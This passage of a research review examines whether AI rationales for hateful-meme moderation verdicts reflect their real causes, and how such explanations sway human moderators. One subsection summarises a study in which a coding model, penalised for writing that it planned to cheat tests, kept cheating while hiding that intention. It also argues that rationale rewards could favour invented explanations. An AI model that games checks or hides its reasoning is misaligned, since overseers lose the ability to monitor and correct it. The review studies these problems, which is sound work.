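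Mei and colleagues could run a simple version of early answering on ExPO-HM with little extra work. Its training already measures how certain the model is of its label after the full rationale, so they would only have to repeat the measurement without the rationale.

### Planting a cue

Another approach is to add something irrelevant that pushes the model towards one answer and see whether the explanation mentions it. A researcher could add the line "another moderator marked this as hateful" to the prompt, or put a red warning symbol in the corner of the meme. If the verdict changes but the rationale discusses only stereotypes, the rationale has left out a cause.

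Balasubramanian and colleagues added cues to 100 questions about which of two objects in a picture is closer to the camera. The cues included a written hint, a hint inside the picture, and a thicker box around one object. The researchers compared each model's accuracy when the cue pointed to the right answer and when it pointed to the wrong one. When an answer followed the cue, GPT-4.1 classified the model's reasoning as relying on the cue, mentioning but dismissing it, or leaving it out. Reasoning counted as faithful only if it was classified as relying on the cue.

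Models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning mentioned the cues far more often than ordinary models or models fine-tuned on written reasoning, which almost never did. Even the reinforcement-learning models mentioned cues in the picture less often than cues in the text. In some answers, the reasoning led to the correct object but was followed by an abrupt switch to the other one. A moderator could notice a switch like that, but not a cue that the rationale never mentions.

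A verdict isn't necessarily more reliable because its rationale mentions a cue. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked models for the colour of a shape and marked a wrong answer in the picture. They then added a written hint for the same wrong answer. The table counts only scenes that the model had answered correctly without cues.

| Model and cues | Wrong answer, cue named | Wrong answer, no cue named | Cue resisted and named | Cue resisted, not named |
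|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, picture only | 4 | 40 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, picture and text | 43 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, picture only | 6 | 2 | 26 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, picture and text | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |

When the hint was added, Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned the cues much more often but also followed them slightly more often, in 49 of 50 scenes instead of 44. The newer Qwen3.5-9B followed the cues less often. When both cues were present, all 48 of its explanations named at least one, but it followed them in exactly half of those cases, so a mention did not show whether the answer was wrong.

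Asking the model to disclose more did not reduce its errors. For 40 of the scenes, Rahimiakbar and colleagues also told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. The number of wrong answers that mentioned no cue fell from 6 to 0, but the total number of wrong answers stayed at 39.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B is also the model in many of the meme experiments. When it answered wrongly with both cues present, its explanation mentioned only the text cue in 35 of 49 cases, only the picture cue in 3, both in 5 and neither in 6. If it treats memes the same way, its rationales will tend to report the influence of the caption and leave out that of the picture. But a mark that endorses an answer is different from a kitchen or a rainbow flag that belongs to the meme, so the proportions may not be the same. The test also detects only the influence of cues that researchers planted.

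### Comparing what matters with what the rationale names

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, test the content of the question itself. A helper model lists the concepts in a question, such as a person's job or gender, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The effect of a concept C on the answer is

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of KL( P(Y | x with c′) ‖ P(Y | x) )

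Here x is the original question, Y is the answer and c′ is an alternative value of the concept. KL measures how much the change shifts the probabilities of the answers, and is zero when they stay the same. Next, the helper model counts how often the explanations name each concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two lists, with a maximum of 1.

Here is how the results might look for a model that relies on the word "dishwasher" in the truck meme. The numbers are invented.

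| Concept | Effect on the verdict | Share of rationales that name it |
|---|---|---|
| The word "dishwasher" | 0.60 | 100% |
| The woman in the picture | 0.02 | 100% |
| The truck | 0.01 | 10% |

The correlation of 0.51 looks respectable even though the rationale's main claim, that the woman turns the joke into an insult, is false as an account of the verdict. The second row is more useful to a moderator than the correlation. Three concepts are also too few for a reliable correlation, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model to pool information across questions.

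They tested three models, now old, on 30 questions designed to bring out social bias. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the margins of error are wide enough that the order could be due to chance. On 30 medical questions, the same models scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. One of the social questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks who is generally incompetent. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers and their tasks had an effect of 0.03, but its explanations always mentioned the tasks and never mentioned wealth.

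When the question mentioned the men's wealth, GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and gave the question's ambiguity as its reason. When the researchers removed the wealth, it often chose the man who was asking for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues conclude that safety training made the model cautious when a social identity was present, and that its explanations did not reveal this. A moderation model could similarly flag any meme that mentions Muslims and then write a rationale about a stereotype. Researchers could test for this by replacing "Muslims" with "dentists" in a harmless joke and checking whether the model stops flagging it.

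### When writing the reason first made things worse

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) compares explanations written before and after the answer. An image editor removed one object from each of several thousand pictures, and eight open models answered a question about both versions. For each pair of pictures, the researchers measured how far the answer probabilities moved:

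shift = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|

Here p_k and q_k are the probabilities of answer k before and after the edit. With two possible labels, the shift is the change in the probability of one of them. If removing the woman from a meme lowered the probability of "hateful" from 0.9 to 0.3, the shift would be 0.6. Another model checked whether the explanations mentioned the object. A faithful explainer should mention objects more often when removing them causes larger shifts, so the score is the correlation between shifts and mentions.

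Explanations written after the answer scored higher than reasoning written before it for all eight models on both datasets. The average correlations were 0.30 and 0.26 for explanations written after, compared with 0.20 and 0.13 for reasoning written before. Even the higher correlations are low, so the explanations often left out objects that mattered and mentioned ones that didn't.

A cruder version of the test would have missed most of this, because it counts a failure only when removing an object changes the answer and the explanation omits that object. Removing one object seldom changed the answer, so every model scored between 0.86 and 0.96 on that version.

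Some of the difference between the two orders may be noise. As a control, the researchers had the editor redraw 500 pictures without removing anything. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned first, redrawing alone changed 8.0% of its answers, while removing an object changed 13.8%. When it answered first, the figures were 3.6% and 9.4%. A larger share of the changes was therefore unrelated to the object when the model reasoned first, which would lower the correlation even if the explanations were equally faithful. The researchers also switched off the models' built-in thinking, so the results are for reasoning requested in a prompt.

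Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that tests based on altered inputs are unreliable for language models. A model can give different answers to the same input, removing a comma can change its prediction, and it may rely on general knowledge when evidence is removed. These are good reasons to run each meme several times and include a neutral edit, such as a new font. The tests can still be useful, because the object-removal study found effects well above those of its neutral edit.

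### Asking the model about its own reasons

In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed ArC, a set of measures that doesn't require changing the text. They first prompt a model to classify a text as toxic or non-toxic and list its reasons. They then give it the text and the reasons again and prompt it to assess whether the reasons are enough. Finally, if the model classified the text as toxic, they give it one reason at a time and prompt it to assess whether each is sufficient by itself. If it classified the text as non-toxic, they give it the list with one reason missing and prompt it to assess whether anything more is needed.

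The score for a single reason is

RS = w · C · (1 − N)

where w is 1 if the model calls the reason sufficient, 0.5 if it is doubtful and 0.1 if it calls it insufficient. C is its confidence in that answer. N is high if the model then confidently adds further reasons that differ from its original ones.

Mothilal and colleagues tested three Llama models and Ministral-8B on five collections of toxic text. Llama-70B reaffirmed its full list of reasons more than 90% of the time, but scored only 0.06 to 0.14 on the sufficiency of single reasons. Llama-8B scored highest on that measure, at 0.34 to 0.38. It often labelled a reason sufficient and then added more. Llama-3B and Ministral-8B scored about 0.04, partly because their responses repeated that the text was toxic instead of answering the question.

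The rule about single reasons would produce misleading scores for memes. Neither "the picture shows a woman" nor "the caption mentions a dishwasher" is enough on its own to make the truck meme hateful, but a model that correctly called both insufficient would get a low score. The rule makes sense only if each reason already connects the picture to the caption.

ArC measures whether a model's statements agree with each other, which Mothilal and colleagues distinguish from faithfulness. A model could defend its explanation of the dishwasher joke perfectly in every round even if the word "dishwasher" alone had produced the label. Failing ArC is a reason to distrust a rationale, but passing it is little evidence of what caused the verdict.

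A moderator can learn more about what produced a verdict by asking the model what change would reverse it and then making that change. If the model says the truck meme would be harmless with an appliance in place of the woman, the moderator can swap the picture and check whether the verdict changes. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested this with text and found that the changes models proposed often did not reverse their predictions as intended. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models do better.

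### Flip rates on pairs of memes

Counterfactual pairs already contain such changes. In MuPHI, the two memes of a pair have the same picture and different captions, while Saha and colleagues used pairs from Hateful Memes that have the same caption and different pictures. They report the flip rate, which is the share of pairs in which the model gives the two memes different labels, and the correct flip rate, which is the share in which both labels are right.

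Suppose a model labels 100 pairs as follows.

| Result | Pairs | Flip? | Correct flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels right | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Both labels wrong | 10 | Yes | No |
| Both memes labelled "harmful" | 45 | No | No |
| Both memes labelled "benign" | 15 | No | No |

The flip rate is 40% and the correct flip rate is 30%, so the model flipped 10% of the pairs backwards. Its accuracy is 60%, because it also gets one meme right in each of the 60 pairs that it didn't flip. A classifier that always answers "harmful" has a flip rate of zero and an accuracy of 50%. Coin tosses would give a flip rate of about 50% and a correct flip rate of about 25%.

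For models without further training, the correct flip rate (the share of pairs in which the model responded correctly to the new picture) peaked at 35% on MuPHI and 25% on 1,050 pairs from Hateful Memes. The Hateful Memes peak is no higher than coin tosses would reach, although a model with few backward flips can still be more accurate than a coin.

Saha and colleagues trained three models with CHIL, which rewards the written reasoning as well as the label. CHIL raised the correct flip rate for all three models on both collections. The table gives percentages for two of them, after label-only training and then after CHIL.

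| Model | Pairs | Flip rate | Correct flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MuPHI | 21.5 → 25.4 | 21.3 → 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Hateful Memes | 18.5 → 30.9 | 16.3 → 20.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | MuPHI | 59.5 → 59.7 | 59.3 → 59.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | Hateful Memes | 31.3 → 31.6 | 28.8 → 29.3 |

The third model, Qwen3-VL-8B, had the largest gain on Hateful Memes, 5.4 points. InternVL3-8B hardly changed. On Hateful Memes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B became more sensitive to the picture but no better at interpreting it. About two thirds of its additional flips were backwards, and its accuracy on these pairs, calculated from the two rates, fell from about 57% to 55%.

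The MuPHI figures for this model seem to conflict. After CHIL training on MuPHI, it scored 96.9 on the 96 test memes, which means about three mistakes. A model that accurate can't fail on three quarters of the pairs formed from the same memes. Either the pairs include other memes or the table describes a model with different training, but the paper doesn't specify which.

Flip rates measure whether the verdict changes with the evidence. They test the rationale only when someone also checks its wording. Suppose a model's rationale for calling the truck meme hateful is that it compares the woman to an appliance. If the verdict stays "hateful" when the woman is removed, that explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. If the verdict changes to "benign" and the new rationale describes an ordinary appliance, the explanation has passed the test. If the verdict changes but neither rationale mentions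 what is in the picture, the model used evidence that it left out of its rationales. Saha and colleagues had the pairs, the rationales and a judge to grade them, but they reported the flips and the grades separately.

### Rewards that shape the wording

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers trained a reasoning model on coding tasks, and it often wrote that it planned to cheat the tests that checked its code. When they penalized such statements, the model learned to hide its intention and kept cheating. The researchers therefore advise against strong pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning.

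None of the rewards for meme rationales penalizes a model for mentioning a shortcut. A reward for the correct label alone doesn't depend on the rationale's wording, so OpenAI's result gives little reason to worry about that reward. According to Balasubramanian and colleagues, the reinforcement-learning models that named planted cues most often had learned mainly from rewards for correct answers. But those models differed from the rest in many other ways.

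CHIL's verifier does influence how a model words its rationale. If a model labels the truck meme by the word "dishwasher" alone and says so, the verifier is instructed to give it 0 out of 3 for connecting picture and text, because the reasoning uses only one of them. With full marks on the other two questions, this accurate rationale would receive a total reward of 1.27, while an invented account of how the woman and the caption combine could get 1.40.

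That small difference in reward can have a large effect because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. If all eight answers have the correct label, but four explanations are honest and four are invented, the honest answers get an advantage of −1 and the invented ones +1. The advantages would be just as large if half the answers had the wrong label. So even with all eight labels correct, training would push the model strongly towards the invented account, whatever it used to reach its verdict.

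Rewarding similarity to a reference text, as Kmainasi and colleagues do, could have the same effect, because references explain what is wrong with the meme and never mention the unreliable cues a classifier may use. ExPO-HM's entropy reward is less direct. It favours text that leaves little doubt about the label, and a false account of how the verdict was reached can do that as well as a true one.

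Meme classifiers may not behave like OpenAI's model, for two reasons. OpenAI's model openly wrote out its plans to cheat before it stopped mentioning them, but a meme classifier that relies on one word may never have been able to report that. CHIL may also change how the classifier decides, not just how it writes, which would fit its better scores on unfamiliar collections.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* found that guiding models with rationales in the prompt brought their explanations closer to human ones but made them less faithful. This suggests that CHIL's verifier might have the same effect. To test this, someone could train a model with and without the verifier, plant a cue in the test memes, and count how often the cue changes the verdict without appearing in the rationale.

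### How much of this has been tried on memes

Very little research has tested whether a rationale shows what produced the verdict. For written explanations of toxic text, at least one test, ArC, measures consistency. For meme rationales, there appears to be no published test that cuts the rationale, plants a cue, or compares the concepts that influenced the verdict with those the rationale names, although a test reported in a paper's appendix would be easy to miss.

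Two related papers come close to testing whether a rationale shows what produced the verdict. *X-MuTeST* (2026) deals with hate speech in plain text, where an explanation is often a set of highlighted words. Researchers can test such an explanation by deleting the words and classifying the text again. A meme rationale may depend on a stereotype that appears nowhere in the meme, so it can't be deleted in the same way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines models' justifications for their verdicts on hateful memes and includes cases where the label is correct but the reasoning is flawed. But a flawed justification could still be faithful, if the model did decide for a bad reason.

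Hee and Lee's analysis of IntMeme shows which words of an interpretation influenced the label. This is evidence that the classifier used the text, but not that it used the text's meaning. Saha and colleagues published maps of the parts of a meme that contributed to particular words in a rationale. When the CHIL model wrote "problematic" about one meme, the map highlighted a fire and the word "fight", while maps from label-only training were more diffuse. The maps cover only a few chosen examples, and they link words in the rationale to the meme, so they don't show whether the verdict came from the rationale.

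## What do the explanations do to moderators and to users whose posts are removed?

Moderators have little time to check a rationale. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) timed professional moderators at Snapchat, who spent an average of 18 seconds on each post. That is long enough to read a short explanation, but not to alter the post and see whether the verdict changes. Moderators therefore have to judge the rationale by how convincing it is, even though a convincing rationale can misdescribe the post or leave out what caused it to be flagged.

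People still make most moderation decisions. *HateBuffer* (2025) cites a 2024 transparency report in which X said it automatically handled only 0.25% of posts flagged for hate speech. Explanations that mislead moderators could therefore affect a great many posts. Few experiments have measured this effect with memes, so most of the evidence comes from tweets, other text posts and exam questions.

### Explanations for either label

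*Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) tested how explanations change people's opinion of a post. The study used 100 tweets and explanations from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now very old. The tweets came from a dataset in which three annotators had labelled each one. The team picked 25 tweets that no annotator had called hateful, and 25 each that one, two and all three had. The annotators had therefore disagreed about half the tweets, and the study treated the majority label as correct.

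For each tweet, GPT-3 wrote one explanation of why it was hateful and another of why it was not, whatever the correct label. It wrote each explanation in two versions, one short and direct and the other step by step. In response to a separate prompt, it gave only the tweet's context. The team recruited 2,400 people in the United States, and each rated one tweet from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). The table gives the average ratings.

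| What people read with the tweet | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Short argument for "hateful" | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Short argument for "not hateful" | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both short arguments | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step-by-step argument for "hateful" | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step-by-step argument for "not hateful" | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Both step-by-step arguments | 3.13 | 4.11 |
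| Context only | 2.82 | 4.05 |

When people read a short argument for the wrong label, their average rating rose from 3.16 to 3.64 for non-hateful tweets and fell from 3.96 to 3.57 for hateful ones. They now rated the non-hateful tweets slightly higher, so on average they could no longer tell the two groups apart.

Short arguments for the correct label had the opposite effect. They widened the gap between the two groups from 0.80 to 1.21 points, mostly because people became more lenient towards the non-hateful tweets. Whether such explanations help overall therefore depends on how often the model is right. If it argues for the correct label a share p of the time, the average gap is

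1.21p − 0.07(1 − p)

which is larger than 0.80 only if p is above 68%. LLaVA, the model that wrote ExplainHM's arguments, preferred the correct label for only 57% of the Hateful Memes test set, while DR-HM was 84.7% accurate. The threshold for memes may be different, and it also depends on the style of the explanation. Step-by-step arguments did less damage when they were wrong, perhaps because GPT-3 had to construct such convoluted cases that people did not believe them.

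One of the tweets suggested that someone should "maybe ban the nazis" before worrying about what its author was tweeting. Without an explanation, three people rated it 2, 2 and 4. GPT-3's short argument for "hateful" was that the tweet played down the severity of Nazi ideology, and the three people who read that argument rated it 4, 1 and 4. Three others read the step-by-step argument for "not hateful", and all rated the tweet 1.

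### How many verdicts changed

Wang, Hee and colleagues also report that explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets. But they counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority label from three people who read an explanation differed from the majority label from three others who read none. The second group was not necessarily right, and the two groups could also have disagreed by chance.

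Suppose that 80% of all readers would call a certain tweet hateful. A group of three then has an 89.6% chance of a "hateful" majority, and two such groups reach different verdicts 2 × 0.896 × 0.104, or about 19%, of the time. Some tweets are clearer than this and some are less clear, but 20% could be close to what would happen without explanations. A second group without explanations would have shown whether it was. The shifts in the average ratings are better evidence of persuasion, because several are too large to be likely by chance.

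Showing both arguments barely changed the average ratings. Many individual verdicts still changed when people read the two short arguments, and fewer did with the step-by-step pair. But the step-by-step pair averaged 173 words, against 75 for the short pair, and could run past the bottom of a phone screen. Of the 300 people who received it, 69 never scrolled down, so they may have seen only the argument for "hateful", which came first. When the team excluded their ratings, the number of changed verdicts fell further. That doesn't prove that reading both sides reduced the changes, since people who scroll to the end may be more careful anyway.

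### Moderators who do this for a living

Calabrese and colleagues tested 25 professional moderators, whereas the people in the survey above were not moderators and none of them knew a platform's rules by heart. Each moderator judged 2,400 English text posts. A third of the posts had no explanation, a third had a generic one that gave the wording of the rule the post supposedly broke, and a third had a structured one that marked the relevant parts of the post itself. For "immigrants are parasites", the structured explanation would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

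Structured explanations saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, while generic ones made no measurable difference. With structured explanations, nine moderators became clearly faster, thirteen showed no clear change and three became slower. The explanations may not have caused the slowdown, because all three had seen the structured ones first, when the posts were still unfamiliar to them.

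In a survey afterwards, 21 of the 25 moderators preferred the structured explanations. Fifteen had used these consistently, while only two had consistently used the generic ones. Most looked at the generic explanations only when in doubt.

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy. Overall accuracy isn't a sensitive measure here, because a moderator who always chose "violation" would have been right on the 90% of posts that broke a rule. But the team also planted errors in the explanations. One post in ten broke no rule but had an explanation describing a violation, and another one in ten broke a rule but had an explanation with the wrong reason. The moderators were not significantly less accurate on these posts with explanations than without them.

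This is the most reassuring result on over-reliance, and it comes from the people whose over-reliance matters most, but it may not apply to model-written rationales. The correct explanations came from human annotations because the best available model was too inaccurate. They were also only labels on a few words. A reader can easily check a wrong label against the words it marks, but may be persuaded by the argument in a wrong paragraph.

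### Faster is not better

An explanation can make moderators faster but less accurate, or the reverse. A moderator who accepts every flag after reading the first line of the explanation will be very fast, but no more accurate than the classifier. One who checks an unfamiliar reference may take twice as long but prevent a mistake.

A moderator who spends 18 seconds on each post needs about five hours to review 1,000. Structured explanations would save about 22 minutes of that. If they also raised the moderator's error rate by one percentage point, the moderator would make ten more wrong decisions. Calabrese and colleagues found no such increase, but a study that reported only the time saved would not have revealed one.

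Platforms have good reason to want faster moderation. In a simulation, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that platforms' reported numbers of moderators were too small to substantially reduce people's exposure to hate on Twitter. German posts required about 1,000 moderators, and Arabic posts at least ten times as many. A time saving of 7.4% lets 1,000 moderators do the work of about 1,080, which is useful but nowhere near enough.

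The same study also shows why accuracy matters. Of the tweets that the detection system scored as most hateful, an average of 38% were offensive but did not target a protected group. Moderators who review posts flagged by such a system will see many like these, and a one-sided argument that a post is hateful could easily lead them to mistake an insult for hate speech.

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, tried to improve the decisions themselves. They trained a language model to output only short findings that a recommendation does not already reflect. They measured the value of a set of findings by how much it raises the best result a person could achieve, compared with having the recommendation alone, so a text that only repeats why a post looks hateful has no value, even if it is well written. Guo and colleagues report that the findings improved people's decisions in a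 content moderation experiment whose plan they had registered in advance.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

The other recent experiments concern general knowledge, common sense and science, so their results apply to moderation only by analogy. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, told models to convince readers of the second-best answer to each of 500 commonsense questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating of these wrong answers from 2.96 to 3.53. The effects for Claude and GPT-3.5 were only 0.06 and 0.10 points. It is hard to say how persuasive each model was, because the groups of raters already differed before seeing any explanation, with average ratings of the same answers ranging from 2.96 to 3.74.

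Model-written arguments can sway people even on everyday questions, where they can rely on common sense. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 plausibility ratings for answers to 100 such questions. When GPT-4o argued for a wrong answer, people rated that answer almost half a point higher out of 5. But when it argued for the correct answer, they rated that answer lower, by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious makes people doubt it. If this also happens in moderation, a long justification could make a clear case of hate speech look debatable. However, GPT-3's short arguments for "hateful" did not lower the ratings of hateful tweets.

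In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people how much they trusted 40 AI answers, 30 of them wrong. In about 65% of cases, people said their trust depended on the explanation. In those cases, trust averaged 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones. People who relied on their own knowledge distinguished the two much better, averaging 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones. Trust in wrong answers was about a point lower on easy questions than on hard ones.

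The most trusted wrong explanations resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. People in the study could not distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The study does not show that the explanations made people more trusting, because Fan and colleagues had removed the least trustworthy explanations beforehand and nobody saw an answer without an explanation.

Explanations can also help. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whom to trust, with and without model-written explanations. Accuracy was 29% higher with explanations, and confidence was 25% higher. The benefit in such a study depends on how often the model is right, and higher confidence is a disadvantage when the model is wrong.

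Herrewijnen and colleagues connect findings of this kind to automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations. The risk is probably greatest for memes with obscure references, which are also the ones moderators most need explained. Moderators can't use their own knowledge to judge these memes, and an explanation that names a person or a code will seem expert.

There is little evidence from memes themselves. Lin and colleagues reported that people labelled memes more accurately after reading both of ExplainHM's arguments. Hee and Lee had students rate IntMeme's interpretations, but did not measure whether the interpretations changed anyone's verdict. In their rainbow-flag example, the label was right but the interpretation was about mental illness. A moderator misled by the interpretation could remove the meme but misidentify the group it attacks, or keep it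 up as a comment on mental health.

### What the law requires after a removal

In the European Union, a platform has to tell users why it removed their posts. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a statement of reasons when a service removes or restricts a post because it is illegal or breaks the service's own rules. The statement has to include:

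- what the service did and, where relevant, for how long and in which countries
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- whether the service used automated means to find the post or to make the decision
- the law or rule in question, and why the post violates it
- how the user can contest the decision

The statement also has to be clear and as specific as is reasonably possible, so that the user can make a proper complaint. The service therefore has to explain how the rule applies to the post, not just quote the rule. For a meme, it has to explain the link between the picture and the caption, which is the purpose of a rationale.

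Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, though it exempts most small companies. If a complaint shows that the decision was unfounded, the platform has to reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make them solely by automated means. A model can still sort the complaints and draft the replies. The article doesn't specify how much of the work a person has to do, so a reviewer who approves a fluent draft after a few seconds could leave the decision almost entirely to the model.

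### An appeal about a birthday cake

Suppose someone posts a photo of their grandmother, who has just turned 88 and plays in a marching band, with a birthday cake and the caption "88 and still marching". A classifier flags it, with the rationale that 88 is a neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, and that "still marching" celebrates the survival of the movement. The moderator knows that the code is real but doesn't know who the woman is, and removes the post.

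If the notice mentioned only the rule against hate speech, the poster might not know what was wrong and might argue that the post insults nobody, which doesn't answer the objection. With the rationale, they know which interpretation to contest and can reply with the woman's age and a photo of the band. Even a mistaken rationale can make a good appeal possible if it identifies the reference it relies on.

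The complaint then goes to a reviewer. According to Calabrese and colleagues, appeal reviewers are often the same moderators who review flags, so they may be under the same time pressure. If the reviewer starts with the rationale, the code may seem decisive again. A model that drafts the reply could easily add that extremists often give innocent explanations for their symbols, which is true but isn't evidence about this post.

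The reviewer should look for evidence of whether the poster meant the number as an extremist code, such as extremist posts elsewhere on the account or comments from people who read it as one. The poster's explanation can't settle the question, because someone who did mean the code could give the same explanation. Some platforms' rules may also prohibit certain symbols regardless of intent. But if only the number suggests extremism, the reviewer should restore the post.

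Suppose instead that the classifier had ignored the number and reacted to the word "marching", which was common in extremist memes in its training data. The poster would win the appeal by refuting a reason that had nothing to do with why the post was flagged, and the classifier might flag the next picture of the band too. The notice would still describe the moderator's decision correctly, since the moderator removed the post because of the code, even though the rationale is unfaithful to the classifier. If the platform had removed the post automatically, the notice would have given a false reason for the removal.

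### Who writes the notices

Public records contain too little information to tell whether language models commonly write these notices. Article 17 requires platforms to disclose automated detection and automated decisions, but it does not explicitly require them to disclose that a model wrote the explanation. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) lists writing statements of reasons among the uses of language models in moderation, but it doesn't name a platform that does this.

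None of the experiments discussed here tested people whose own posts a platform had removed. A platform could test this by sending some users only the rule and others the rule with a rationale, then comparing how well each group understood the decision and how many of its appeals succeeded. The platform would also have to watch for misuse. Hee and Lee acknowledge that people could use detailed interpretations to make more hateful memes, and a notice that explains which coded reference led to a post's removal could help its author disguise the next one.

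### Arguments for both sides

Two-sided explanations have more evidence behind them than the other proposed safeguards. Sekwenz and colleagues tested them on 450 people who reported illegal posts under Article 16 of the DSA, which covers reports from users. Each person saw a feed of twelve posts, two of which were illegal under German criminal law, and had to choose the legal provision that applied. One group received a single AI suggestion with a short rationale, another received arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no AI help. The AI help was correct for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

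When the AI's help was wrong, people shown two-sided arguments chose the correct provision more often than people shown a single suggestion. The single suggestion sped up decisions when it was right, but it did not improve the reasons people wrote in their reports, and in some cases made them worse than those written without AI. This is good evidence that two-sided arguments are safer than a single suggestion, but it doesn't show that they are better than no AI.

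*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) did include a condition without explanations. Participants judged AI answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half the answers were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
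| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

With the two-sided explanation, people accepted more correct answers than with no explanation, and fewer wrong answers than with anything else the team tried. But each group had about 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so every percentage in the last column is based on about 100 judgements. The difference between 54.2% and 46.9% is about one standard error and could easily be chance. People also found the one-sided argument helpful more often than the two-sided one (83% to 72%), so a platform that chose by user satisfaction would pick the riskier one.

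Two-sided explanations also have a drawback, because a weak objection can make people doubt something they had understood. In the experiment by Palta and colleagues, reading both arguments lowered the ratings of correct answers by 0.75 points on one set of questions and 0.65 on the other, while the ratings of wrong answers barely changed. Correct answers still scored higher, but their lead shrank from about 1.8 to 1.0 points on the first set and from 1.9 to 1.5 on the second.

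With GPT-3's two short arguments, the gap between hateful and non-hateful tweets was 0.83 points, almost the same as with no explanation. Adding the second argument removed both the harm of a wrong explanation and the benefit of a correct one. Two-sided texts may work better when people have to act on the objections. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) reports that AI feedback improved the notes people write to add context to misleading posts.

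### Naming the rule and the target

The experiment by Calabrese and colleagues is good evidence for short, structured explanations, at least as a way to save time. Moderators mostly ignored the rule when it was given alone, so the explanation has to show how the rule applies to the post.

A structured explanation of a meme could name the rule, the group under attack, the relevant object in the picture and the relevant words. But the harm often depends on a reference that appears in neither the picture nor the words, so marking parts of the meme can't show it. The explanation for the birthday post would still need a sentence about the code. Nobody has yet tested this format on memes with professional moderators.

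Moderators in the same study said that slang, unknown symbols and missing cultural context most often left them unsure. This suggests that background information without a verdict could help them. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) takes this approach, using language models to give cultural context to moderators who judge hate speech from other countries.

GPT-3's context-only texts give this idea some support. People rated them less persuasive than any of the arguments, yet the gap between hateful and non-hateful tweets grew from 0.80 to 1.23 points, slightly more than with short arguments for the correct label. (The paper's table gives a smaller change for the non-hateful tweets than its averages imply, so the gap may be 1.13.) But Wang, Hee and colleagues found that, for many hateful tweets, most people who read the context chose "not hateful". Background information seems promising as an aid, but it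 can leave out the detail that makes a post hateful.

### Showing uncertainty

Confidence scores are meant to help moderators judge when to be careful. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, summarised by Palod and colleagues, the scores helped people adjust their trust to the model's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate. People still couldn't tell which answers were wrong among those with the same score.

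The confidence scores also have to be informative. ExPO-HM, among the most accurate systems that explain memes, assigned its wrong verdicts an average confidence of about 99%. Displaying that number would make its mistakes more convincing.

Explanations might be more useful if they specified what is uncertain. A moderator who reads "88 may be a neo-Nazi code or the woman's age" knows what to check, which is not clear from "87% hateful". Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that models express uncertainty in words, but report no experiment on whether this improves decisions.

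### Asking for the human verdict first

A platform could also hide the rationale until the moderator has made a first decision, so that they have their own reading of the post to compare with the model's. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways to make people think before they accept AI advice, using decisions about healthier meals. Together, these measures reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people liked them less.

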